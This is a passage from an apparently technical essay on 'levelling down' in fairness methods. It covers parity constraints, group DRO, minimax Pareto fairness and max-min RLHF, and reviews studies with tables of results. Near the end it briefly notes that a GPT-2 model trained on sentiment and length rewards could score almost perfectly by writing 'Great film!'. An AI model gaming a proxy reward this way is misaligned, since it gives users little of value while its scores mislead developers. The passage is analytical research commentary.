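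Dividing the group further would reveal the minority if the developer knew where to divide it. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and each additional group gives the max-min objective another noisy score that could be the lowest by chance.

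## Levelling down in classifiers: equal error rates and group DRO

Reward scores are hard to compare between groups partly because they can't be checked against a known right answer. Classifiers avoid much of this difficulty. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays with and without signs of disease, and researchers who know the correct categories can count its mistakes for each group. They can then see fairly directly whether a method meant to help the worst-served group has left every group worse off. They have found clear cases of this, mostly with methods that aim for equal results.

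Those methods use parity constraints, which require a measure such as an error rate to be equal across groups. Worst-group methods are instead designed to minimise the highest group error, regardless of the gaps between groups.

### Equal recall in cancer screening

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a system that predicts patients' risk of lung cancer. Its recall, the share of future cancers that it correctly flags, is lower for Black patients than for white patients. A developer can raise recall for Black patients by flagging more of those the system is unsure about. This finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, which do less harm than missed cancers. If a gap remains once there are too many false alarms, the developer can close it only by flagging fewer white patients. This misses more cancers in white patients without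 helping any Black patient.

Some invented figures show why a developer might take that last step without intending any harm. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop cancer. The system flags 60 of these cancers among Black patients and 80 among white patients.

| Option | Recall, Black patients | Recall, white patients | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60% | 80% | 0 |
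| Flag 25 more Black patients | 70% | 80% | 5 |
| Flag 75 more Black patients | 80% | 80% | 35 |
| Flag 25 more Black patients and 16 fewer white patients | 70% | 70% | 9 |

The first 25 Black patients each have a 40% chance of cancer, so flagging them finds 10 cancers and adds 15 false alarms. The next 50 each have only a 20% chance, so flagging them finds 10 more and adds 40 false alarms. The 16 white patients each have a 62.5% chance, so removing their flags misses 10 cancers but avoids 6 false alarms.

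Requiring equal recall does not specify what that recall should be. A system that flagged nobody would meet the requirement, with a recall of zero for both groups. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that meets the requirement. Here that means a recall of 70% for both groups, because it adds 9 errors instead of 35. As Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, changing the predictions that a system is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. They cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that adjusting both groups in this way is optimal if the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

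Mittelstadt and colleagues call this result levelling down, although they use the term more broadly than Parfit does. Compared with the original system, it is a trade-off: Black patients gain ten points of recall and white patients lose ten. But the loss to white patients contributes nothing to the gain, because the developer could have stopped at 70% recall for Black patients and 80% for white patients. That option is better for white patients than 70% for both groups, no worse for Black patients, and produces fewer errors, so lowering white patients' recall from 80% to 70% is levelling down in Parfit's sense.

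They observed the same pattern in Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit. Using the example from its quick-start guide, they imposed three parity measures in turn on a model trained on the Adult dataset of census records. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. Fairness researchers often report only the gap between groups, so a reader cannot tell whether it narrowed because the disadvantaged group's rate rose or because the advantaged group's rate fell.

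### Reasons to reject levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons for rejecting levelling down in machine learning:

1. It harms people needlessly where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
2. It shows a lack of equal concern, and can stigmatise people and weaken solidarity between groups.
3. It wastes an opportunity to correct long-standing inequalities, which is what equality law and fairness research set out to do.
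4. It conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including prioritarianism, pluralist egalitarianism and sufficientarianism, which aims to ensure that everyone has enough.

The argument from needless harm does not depend on the disputed part of Parfit's objection, because even Moderate egalitarians would agree that missing ten cancers without benefiting anyone makes the outcome worse overall.

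To illustrate the lack of equal concern, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The closure made access equal by denying it to everyone, and it expressed contempt for Black residents. The case shows that levelling down can damage relations between people, although O'Neill argued that it can also improve them. The argument is weaker for software whose thresholds patients never see, since they are unlikely to feel insulted by a change to them.

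Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be a temporary tactic. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and supporters of those couples welcomed the decision. A developer could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority, to press a company to build one that works for everyone. But this justification requires a deliberate plan, and levelling down in fairness software usually happens because nobody has considered how the groups became equal.

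### Image classifiers that became worse for both groups

Parity methods can also do more damage than in the cancer example, by lowering results for the group they are supposed to help. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022), which Russell also co-wrote, found this in classifiers trained on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers predicted attributes such as eyeglasses, bangs and smiling, and the two groups were people whom annotators had marked as male and everyone else. The researchers compared seven existing fairness methods with ordinary training and averaged the results over 13 attributes.

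All seven methods reduced accuracy for the worse-served group. Six also reduced it for the better-served group, and the seventh raised it by only 0.03 points. The table shows two of the seven, together with g-SMOTE, Zietlow and colleagues' own method. FairMixup has its own baseline because it used a different network and larger images. For each attribute, "higher" and "lower" refer to the groups with the higher and lower figures.

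| Training method | Accuracy, higher | Accuracy, lower | Recall, higher | Recall, lower | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.46% | 90.14% | 73.88% | 61.34% | 12.54 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 94.42% | 87.86% | 56.11% | 52.34% | 3.77 |
| g-SMOTE | 94.59% | 90.35% | 73.43% | 58.32% | 15.11 |
| Ordinary (FairMixup baseline) | 93.85% | 91.44% | 80.89% | 72.92% | 7.97 |
| FairMixup | 90.42% | 86.36% | 47.85% | 44.27% | 3.58 |

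FairMixup more than halved the recall gap, but recall fell by 33 points for the better-served group and 29 for the worse-served one. Accuracy didn't improve for either group. A researcher who reported only the recall gap and overall accuracy would probably describe this as trading some accuracy for fairness.

To explain such results, Zietlow and colleagues divide a classifier's error into three parts. Noise comes from inconsistent labels, bias from a model's inability to fit the pattern, and variance from the accidents of which examples were in the training data. Image datasets usually have one label per picture, so the noise term is zero, and a large network can fit those labels almost perfectly, so the bias is close to zero as well. This leaves:

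gap in error between groups A and B ≈ |V_A − V_B|

V_A and V_B are the two groups' variances, which show up as errors on new images. A parity constraint on the training images has little to correct, because the network already makes almost no errors on them for either group. The constraint can still shrink the gap on new images by making the network worse overall. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random has the same recall for everyone. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties may narrow the gap this way, by adding noise to training.

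Their own method targets variance directly by blending similar faces into new training images, which gives the network more varied examples. Accuracy rose slightly for both groups, but the recall gap widened from 12.54 to 15.11 points. A developer who judged methods by that gap would have preferred FairMixup or the penalty, even though this was the only method in the table that raised accuracy for both groups.

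Whether a result counts as levelling down can depend on the measure. Domain-independent training, for example, lowered both groups' accuracy by about 0.6 points but raised recall from 72.29% to 75.61% for the better-served group and from 57.09% to 66.05% for the worse-served one. In a task like cancer screening, where missed cases matter most, the higher recall could easily be worth the extra errors.

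### How group DRO works

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, is the best-known worst-group method. Write θ for the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and L₁(θ) for the network's average loss on the first group's examples. The objective is:

choose θ to minimise max[L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₙ(θ)]

Group DRO uses the max-min objective with losses in place of scores. The proof that no available option is better for every group than the chosen one therefore applies to it, but only for losses on the training data.

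Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights during training:

1. Give every group the same weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a training example and measure the network's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
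4. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
5. Update the network to reduce its loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After one example from each, the first group's weight rises from 50% to 52%. If the losses did not change, it would reach 69% after ten examples from each group and 98% after fifty. In practice, the extra weight lowers the first group's loss, and training shifts towards the second group once its loss is higher.

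Oren and colleagues' method for language models instead picked the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found this method unstable in some settings. They also proved that their own algorithm approaches the best achievable worst-group loss when the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the evidence for using the algorithm there comes from experiments.

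### Networks that memorise their training data

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples but misleads a network about a small group:

- In Waterbirds, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.
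- In MultiNLI, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradictions, but in 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs they appear where the first sentence implies the second.

The researchers compared ordinary training with group DRO twice, once with networks trained until they fitted the training data almost perfectly and once with networks stopped early. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on new examples, first for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

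| Dataset | Worst group, near-perfect fit | Worst group, early stopping | Average, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% → 76.9% | 6.7% → 86.0% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| CelebA | 41.1% → 41.1% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 94.6% → 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% → 66.4% | 66.0% → 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |

Group DRO made little or no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI when the networks fit their training data almost perfectly. A network that has memorised its training data has almost no training loss on any group, so the highest group loss, which group DRO minimises, is also close to zero. That loss gives a developer no reason to change anything, even though a network trained on CelebA still does badly on new photographs of blond men.

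Early stopping prevents the network from memorising every example, so the objective affects which ones it learns. On CelebA, ordinary training reached only 14.2% accuracy on the worst group's training examples, while group DRO reached 85.1%. A strong penalty on large values of θ, which also prevents memorisation, had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

Small groups still tend to do worse on new examples than on training examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, to give small groups more weight in training. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C was too large, small groups did better but larger ones did worse.

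A language model could have the same problem if developers trained it long enough to memorise each group's comparisons. A max-min objective would then have almost no effect on the model's answers to new prompts, even if those answers served some groups much worse than others.

### What the other groups lose

The early-stopping results on CelebA show a trade-off rather than levelling down, because the worst group's accuracy was 63.3 points higher under group DRO than under ordinary training. That gap exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, since stopping early lowered the worst group's accuracy under ordinary training from 41.1% to 25.0%. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%.

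The trade-off looks different depending on whether one compares groups or counts people. Suppose blond men are the worst-served group under both methods and are as rare in the test photographs as in the training ones. In every 100,000 photographs, group DRO then makes about 350 fewer mistakes on blond men and about 2,350 more on everyone else, or nearly seven new mistakes for each one avoided. But accuracy for everyone else falls by only about 2.4 points, while accuracy for blond men rises by 41. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off could reasonably accept this trade-off, which is far less steep than those in which a group gains almost nothing.

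Developers can get much of this benefit without a max-min objective. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group raised the worst group's accuracy on CelebA to 83.3%, with the same average accuracy as group DRO. This simpler method is less reliable, because some groups are harder to learn than others of the same size. On MultiNLI it reduced the worst group's accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO increased it to 77.7%.

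More recent work still finds that other groups do worse. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) combines worst-group training with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single person in the training data. Private training caps each example's influence and adds random noise, which makes it harder for a network to learn about small groups. The paper's method draws more examples from groups with high losses and adjusts the cap to keep the privacy guarantee.

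They report that the method improves the worst group's accuracy without reducing average accuracy. But their average weights every group equally, so a large gain for one group can hide losses for others. Leaving out the lowest group under each method changes the result. The table compares standard private training with their method.

| Dataset | Lowest group | Mean of all groups | Mean without the lowest group |
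|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with few 8s | 20.4% → 75.2% | 84.8% → 86.3% | 92.0% → 87.5% |
| CelebA | 16.7% → 64.4% | 67.8% → 75.9% | 84.8% → 79.7% |
| Bank fraud | 0.9% → 46.3% | 50.0% → 57.8% | 66.4% → 61.6% |

The figures in the last column fell by about five points on all three datasets. They would have risen if every group had gained, so at least one group lost accuracy each time. Each trade-off brought a very large gain for the worst-served group. On the bank data, standard private training had labelled almost every application as honest and so missed nearly all the fraud.

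### X-rays and patient records

Results on medical data are less encouraging. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods with ordinary training on two collections containing about 600,000 X-ray images from roughly 130,000 patients. The models predicted a collapsed lung, a fracture, or the absence of any abnormality, and the researchers grouped patients by sex, age, and race or ethnicity.

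Neither group DRO nor two other worst-group methods did significantly better than training on equal numbers of examples from each group. Only the methods that imposed parity lowered results for every group. As the penalty for unequal error rates increased, the rates converged, but the models became worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones in every group, and their risk estimates became less accurate.

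Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about worst-group methods in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, though the two studies share several authors and so are not fully independent. The researchers used patient records from three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They tried separate models for each group, balanced samples, selecting models by their worst group's results, and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these methods improved on ordinary training for any group.

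One result looks like levelling down by a worst-group method. When Pfohl and colleagues used group DRO across age groups to predict deaths in the largest database, results became worse, particularly for younger patients. Neither average loss nor the model's ranking of patients by risk improved for any age group. The only benefit was slightly more accurate risk estimates for patients aged 75 to 90. This does not contradict the no-domination proof, because the results come from patients the model was not trained on.

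The low-ceiling problem may have contributed here too. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those aged 18 to 29. A model that knew only these two rates would have an average loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one, because deaths are harder to predict when they are less rare. Group DRO therefore tends to concentrate on older patients. Pfohl and colleagues also tried subtracting this unavoidable part of the loss, much as Oren and colleagues had done, and that version did the least harm of the five.

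Poor labels can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that an automatic system had labelled as showing no abnormality, and only 64.1% of the labels were correct. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the group for which the X-ray models also seemed to perform worst. Concentrating on that group could train the model to reproduce wrong labels.

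The contrast with Sagawa and colleagues' results probably also reflects how the researchers drew the groups. The group of blond men combines a sex with a correct answer, and was chosen because a shortcut gives the wrong answer for them. Groups such as women or patients over 80 contain both sick and healthy people, so there may be no single shortcut that fails for all of them. Zietlow and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this explanation. They tested a version of their image-blending method that repeatedly checks which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out images and creates more examples for it. With 10,000 training images and groups defined only by sex, the lowest accuracy rose by 0.25 points and the average also rose slightly. When they also divided each sex by the correct answer, the lowest accuracy rose by 2.2 points and the average fell by 0.7. With 160,000 images and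 the same four groups, the lowest accuracy rose by 6.3 points and the average fell by 1.6.

Worst-group training has helped most where ordinary training performs far worse on a small group than the data allow, and in those cases it has usually worsened performance for other groups. Where ordinary training already does about as well as the data allow for each group, worst-group training has little room to improve results. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping particular groups of patients may then require more data about them, or more informative data.

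### Ruling out unnecessary harm

Even when worst-group training works as intended, it can leave better-off groups with more error than necessary, because it compares classifiers only by their worst-group error. A max-min rule has the same flaw when it ranks (10, 5) and (5, 5) equally. In 2020, Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro addressed this with a standard called minimax Pareto fairness, which treats each group's error as a separate objective. A classifier must have the lowest achievable worst-group error, and to rule out unnecessary harm, it must also be impossible for any group to do better without another doing worse.

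With more than two groups, Martinez and colleagues' minimax Pareto fairness can allow classifiers that leximin rules out. If two classifiers have group error rates of (20%, 14%, 10%) and (20%, 16%, 5%), leximin selects the first because its second-highest error rate is lower. Minimax Pareto fairness allows either, because their highest error rates are equal and each has a lower error rate for one of the other groups.

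A developer who must meet a parity requirement can still start from a minimax-fair classifier. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can make such a classifier satisfy parity by deliberately worsening results for the better-served groups, whereas turning an arbitrary classifier with equal error rates into a minimax-fair one is much harder. Going from error rates of (20%, 10%) to (20%, 20%) would be openly levelling down, so the developer would at least know how much worse the requirement makes results for the better-served group.

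Minimax Pareto fairness still permits steep trade-offs, such as choosing error rates of 19.9% for both groups over 20% for one and 1% for the other. It also gives no protection if developers check it only on training data that the network has memorised, where every group's error is zero. To find out whether a classifier harms a group unnecessarily, they have to compare it with alternatives on examples that weren't used to train any of them.

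## Experiments that train language models for the worst-off group

Researchers who train language models for the worst-off group usually report that group's score, and sometimes the average across groups, but seldom every group's score. These summaries can rule out levelling down but cannot prove it. If the lowest score rises, the group that had it must have gained, so this is not levelling down. If the lowest score falls, at least one group has lost, but others may have gained, even if the average also falls.

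### Sorting raters by their choices

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, does not require a developer to know which group each rater belongs to. The developer decides only how many groups there are, and an algorithm sorts the raters:

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
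4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose a rater has made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.34. The other gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.09. The rater joins the first model's group because its product is higher.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 played 60 raters, 30 in each of two groups with opposed tastes. By the fourth round, the algorithm had sorted them all into the correct groups. Real raters would be harder to separate, because their tastes overlap and nobody knows the right number of groups in advance. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by repeatedly updating it towards whichever group had the lower average reward.

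They did this for three pairs of groups. For comparison, they also trained models on a single pooled reward, with different ratios of the first group to the second. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging by each group's taste. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, for the first group and then the second.

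| Pair of groups | Max-min | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: simple answers; expert answers | 57.50, 60.00 | 56.00, 51.97 | 55.11, 45.08 |
| P2: concise answers; informative answers | 54.50, 56.00 | 53.73, 54.00 | 53.96, 45.98 |
| P3: friendly answers; unfriendly answers | 57.78, 55.56 | 55.85, 52.62 | 56.00, 45.00 |

In all three pairs, max-min training did better for both groups than a single reward trained on equal groups. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried ratios of 2:1 and 6:1, for a total of twelve single-reward models. The max-min model had higher win rates for both groups in nine of the twelve comparisons. In the other three, the majority did better under the single reward by at most 1.05 points, while the minority did worse by 4 to 16 points. These three are trade-offs between the groups, so none of the twelve comparisons shows levelling down.

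The size of the gains is uncertain. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The minority's advantage over the 10:1 models is more convincing, because it is at least 10 points in every pair. GPT-4 served as both the raters and the judge, so the test measures how well the models fit GPT-4's version of each taste.

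The max-min models differ from the others both in taking the minimum and in using a separate reward model for each group. Some or all of the improvement might therefore come from the separate reward models, which preserve information that pooling loses. Training another model on the average of the same two rewards would have isolated the effect of the minimum.

### Minorities with few comparisons

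The max-min objective ignores group size, but a small group still provides less data for its reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller experiments, in which GPT-2 completes film reviews, while reducing the minority's share of the data from 20% to 1%. As the share shrank, the minority's score fell further below what it would have been if training had used the true rewards. They describe max-min training on such data as "suboptimal for both subgroups".

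In a variant of the task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority cared mostly about positive reviews and somewhat about length. Max-min training with the true rewards gave the minority a score of 0.81. With learned rewards, the minority scored 0.67 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.59 when it supplied 1%. This drop is roughly what theory predicts, because a group with a twentieth as many comparisons has reward errors about 4.5 times as large.

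If both groups score lower than they would with accurate rewards, the reward errors have harmed both, and the remedy is to measure rewards better rather than change the rule for combining scores.

Mukherjee and colleagues try to improve the measurement by training part of the reward model on everyone's choices and only the last part on each group's own. With a 1% minority, this raised the minority's score on film reviews from 0.59 to 0.69. On grade-school mathematics problems, it raised the minority's score when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.28 at 15% and from 0.30 to 0.27 at 20%. They report only the minority's scores for these comparisons, so the method's effect on the majority is unclear.

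### Worst-group training without a reward model

Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, applies the worst-group idea directly to people's choices. For each comparison, let w be the answer the group preferred and l the one it rejected. The method first measures how far training has shifted the policy towards w:

h = log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − log[π(l) / π₀(l)]

Each group's loss is then the average of −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the objective is to minimise the highest group loss. Before training, h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, h is 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

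Every group therefore starts with the same loss, however well or badly the starting model serves it. The group with the highest loss later in training is the one whose preferences the model has fitted least well, which may not be the group that gets the worst answers.

The algorithm adjusts the groups' weights as group DRO does, except that it multiplies each loss by N/N_g, where N is the size of the whole dataset and N_g the size of the group. A group with a tenth of the data is sampled a tenth of the time, so its losses are multiplied by ten to compensate.

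Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most popular option in a country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They used a variant of the loss, (h − 1/(2β))², which aims for a fixed shift instead of an ever larger one. Across five training runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and it ranked that country's two answers correctly more often. It also narrowed the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest losses.

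The highest loss fell, which means that the worst-served country gained, so the result is not levelling down, at least as measured by the loss. A narrower gap alone would not show this, because it could come from harm to the best-served country. The test is an easy one, since the prompt names the country and no group has to compromise. Each country had only about 30 to 70 test questions.

One simulation by Ramesh and colleagues is closer to the problem of a shared answer. Two groups had opposite priorities, and the model chose among eight actions without information about which group it was serving. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could also measure how much reward each group missed because the model misjudged which action was best. When one group's data were also easier to learn from than the other's, the worst-group version of the squared loss reduced the highest group loss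 compared with the ordinary version, but the worst-served group missed more reward. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The worst-group version of the logarithmic loss did not have this problem, and the worst-served group missed less reward under it than under any other method they tried.

The squared-loss version improved the worst-off group's result on the training measure, but the group's true reward was lower. This shows that a worst-group method can fail to help the group it is meant to help even as its training score improves. It does not prove levelling down, because the other group may have gained.

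Ramesh and colleagues warn that a max-min objective may be too conservative, in that it may lower average performance. They expect the method to help little when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. For cases where the worst group matters less, they offer a version that blends the worst-group loss with the average loss.

### Minimum, average and adaptive aggregation

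In *APPA*, published in April 2026, Srewa and colleagues make the comparison missing from the MaxMin-RLHF experiments. They use the same data, groups and starting model, which was fine-tuned on the most common answer across groups, and change only how they combine the groups' rewards. Minimum aggregation takes the lowest reward for each question, average aggregation takes the mean, and adaptive aggregation gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far.

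The researchers trained three small models on two collections of survey questions. GlobalQA groups people by country, and OQA groups Americans by characteristics such as religion, income and party. Many groups had not answered every question, so a separate model predicted their opinions. The "worst-served country" is therefore the one whose predicted opinions the trained model matches least well.

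In one task, the model ranks the answer options from most to least popular. A Borda score measures how well the ranking matches a group's. With four options, placing the top one correctly earns 4 points out of 10, and placing the second, third and fourth correctly earns 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the average score across groups, followed by the lowest.

| Survey and model | Fine-tuning only | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
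|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.339, 0.329 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| GlobalQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461, 0.450 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| GlobalQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360, 0.351 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.442, 0.429 |
| OQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.471, 0.318 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| OQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402, 0.253 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.499, 0.285 |
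| OQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366, 0.239 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.450, 0.230 |

The result for Llama-3.2-3B on GlobalQA looks most like levelling down. Compared with fine-tuning alone, minimum aggregation lowered the average score from 0.461 to 0.451 and the lowest score from 0.450 to 0.431. Some countries may still have gained. For example, if three countries moved from (0.450, 0.461, 0.472) to (0.470, 0.452, 0.431), the average and lowest scores would match these figures, but the first country would be better off.

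Fine-tuning alone is also the wrong comparison for judging minimum aggregation, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage. Compared with average aggregation, minimum aggregation raised the lowest score from 0.417 to 0.431 but reduced the average from 0.526 to 0.451, a fairly steep trade-off. Minimum aggregation has the higher lowest score in all six rows, so none of these comparisons is an example of levelling down. Its average score across groups is lower in three rows and slightly higher in the other three.

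Minimum aggregation compares less favourably with adaptive aggregation. For Llama-3.2-3B on GlobalQA, every country scored at least 0.487 under adaptive aggregation. Under minimum aggregation, no country scored below 0.431 and the average was 0.451, so at most about 36% of countries can have reached 0.487. The rest would have scored higher under adaptive aggregation. The figures do not establish that every country would have, but they show that the minimum rule missed a policy that was much better for most countries, including the worst-served one. The no-domination proof does not apply here, because Srewa and colleagues take the minimum for each response.

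In the other task, the model lists a probability for each option, so one answer can reflect several groups' views. The choice between minimum and average aggregation usually mattered less here. For Gemma-2-2B on GlobalQA, minimum aggregation gave an average score of 0.834 and a lowest score of 0.808, while average aggregation gave 0.839 and 0.812. For Llama-3.2-3B on OQA, minimum aggregation gave 0.856 and 0.811, while average aggregation gave 0.859 and 0.824. In both cases, the average and the lowest score were lower with minimum aggregation, which may be levelling down, but the differences are small enough to be chance variation between training runs.

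When listing probabilities on GlobalQA, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did much better with minimum aggregation than with average aggregation. The minimum gave an average score of 0.810 and a lowest score of 0.786, compared with 0.726 and 0.706 for average aggregation. Average aggregation did slightly worse on both measures than fine-tuning alone, so max-min methods are not the only ones that can lower both scores. On OQA, the minimum also beat adaptive aggregation, with an average of 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that so small a model responded too weakly to training for the adaptive weights to work. In the ranking task on OQA, the minimum gave the worst-served group a higher score than adaptive aggregation did for both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, but a lower average.

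### A fairness index that rewards equally bad scores

Srewa and colleagues also report a fairness index, which depends on how much the groups' scores differ on each question:

fairness index = average over questions of 1 / (1 + CV²)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. If two groups score 1.0 and 0.5 on a question, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the index is 0.90. If the first group's score falls to 0.5, the index rises to 1, and it is also 1 if both groups score 0.1.

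The index therefore counts levelling down as an improvement whenever it makes scores equal. A max-min objective does not reward equality, but using this index to choose between training methods would. For Llama-3.2-3B in the ranking task on GlobalQA, the index rose from 0.824 after fine-tuning to 0.845 after training with minimum aggregation, even though the average and lowest scores both fell.

The most widespread loss in these experiments came from fine-tuning on the most common answers, a method that does not aim to raise the minimum score. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B had an average ranking score of 0.461 on GlobalQA, and its lowest score for any country was 0.434. Fine-tuning on the most common answers reduced these to 0.339 and 0.329. With that average and minimum, at most about a tenth of countries can still have scored at or above the previous minimum of 0.434, so at least about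 nine in ten must have lost. The fairness index nevertheless rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.831.

### When the maximum beat the minimum

In an earlier study, from December 2025, Srewa and colleagues also tried maximum aggregation, which rewards an answer according to the country that likes it best and so seems to be the opposite of protecting the worst-off. They trained Gemma-2-2B to rank answer options with three different rewards: the Borda score, Kendall's tau (which compares the order of every pair of options) and a reward given only for an exact match. The table gives the average and lowest Borda scores across countries, which were 0.50 and 0.41 for fine-tuning alone.

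| Reward used in training | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.58, 0.47 | 0.54, 0.45 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.46, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.44 |
| Exact match | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.44 |

With all three rewards, maximum aggregation served the worst-off country better than minimum aggregation and produced a higher average. This is probably because the countries agree on many of the questions. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this survey may make it relatively easy to satisfy different groups together. If most improvements help everyone, training can find them more easily with a rule based on any country's approval than with one based on the approval of the least satisfied country.

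The exact-match results also fit the earlier point that the lowest reward is always 0 when two countries rank the options differently. After fine-tuning, training with the minimum barely changed the scores, while training with the average improved them.

Minimum aggregation scored lower than average aggregation on both counts with two of the three rewards. These results may therefore be further cases of levelling down, and the two methods differ only in how they combine the groups' rewards. In the April 2026 study, which used the same model, the same survey and the Borda reward, minimum aggregation instead did better for the worst-served country, giving it 0.420 against 0.359 under average aggregation. The two studies used different training settings, and the reversal suggests that those settings matter at least as much as the choice of rule. Neither study gives good grounds for a general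 claim that minimum aggregation helps or harms the worst-off group.

### Refusals and bland text

The survey experiments could hardly have produced the evasive answers that critics of max-min training worry about. Ramesh and colleagues' model chose a letter, while Srewa and colleagues' models had to give a list of probabilities or a ranking. In the April 2026 study, an answer that a program could not read earned no reward. Refusing to answer would therefore have scored zero with every group, so training discouraged refusals under all three rules.

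In these tasks, blandness could instead mean giving every option a similar probability. A model that did this would avoid strong disagreement with any country but match none closely. The scores measure only how closely each list of probabilities matches a group's opinions, so they do not distinguish a flat list from a sharper one that is equally far off.

Chakraborty and colleagues let Tulu2-7B write freely, and the max-min model's win rates for the friendly and unfriendly groups add up to 113%. If GPT-4 had judged only friendliness, they would have added up to 100%, because every win for one group would have been a loss for the other. This suggests that the answers had also improved in some way that both groups liked, such as being more helpful. The evidence is weak because there were only 50 prompts, and win rates do not measure how often a model refused or hedged.

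In their experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and GPT-2 learned through max-min training to write reviews that were both. The researchers measured positivity with a program that detects positive sentiment, and length by counting words or word fragments. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on both measures by writing "Great film!", which tells a reader little about the film.

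## Evasive answers and over-refusal

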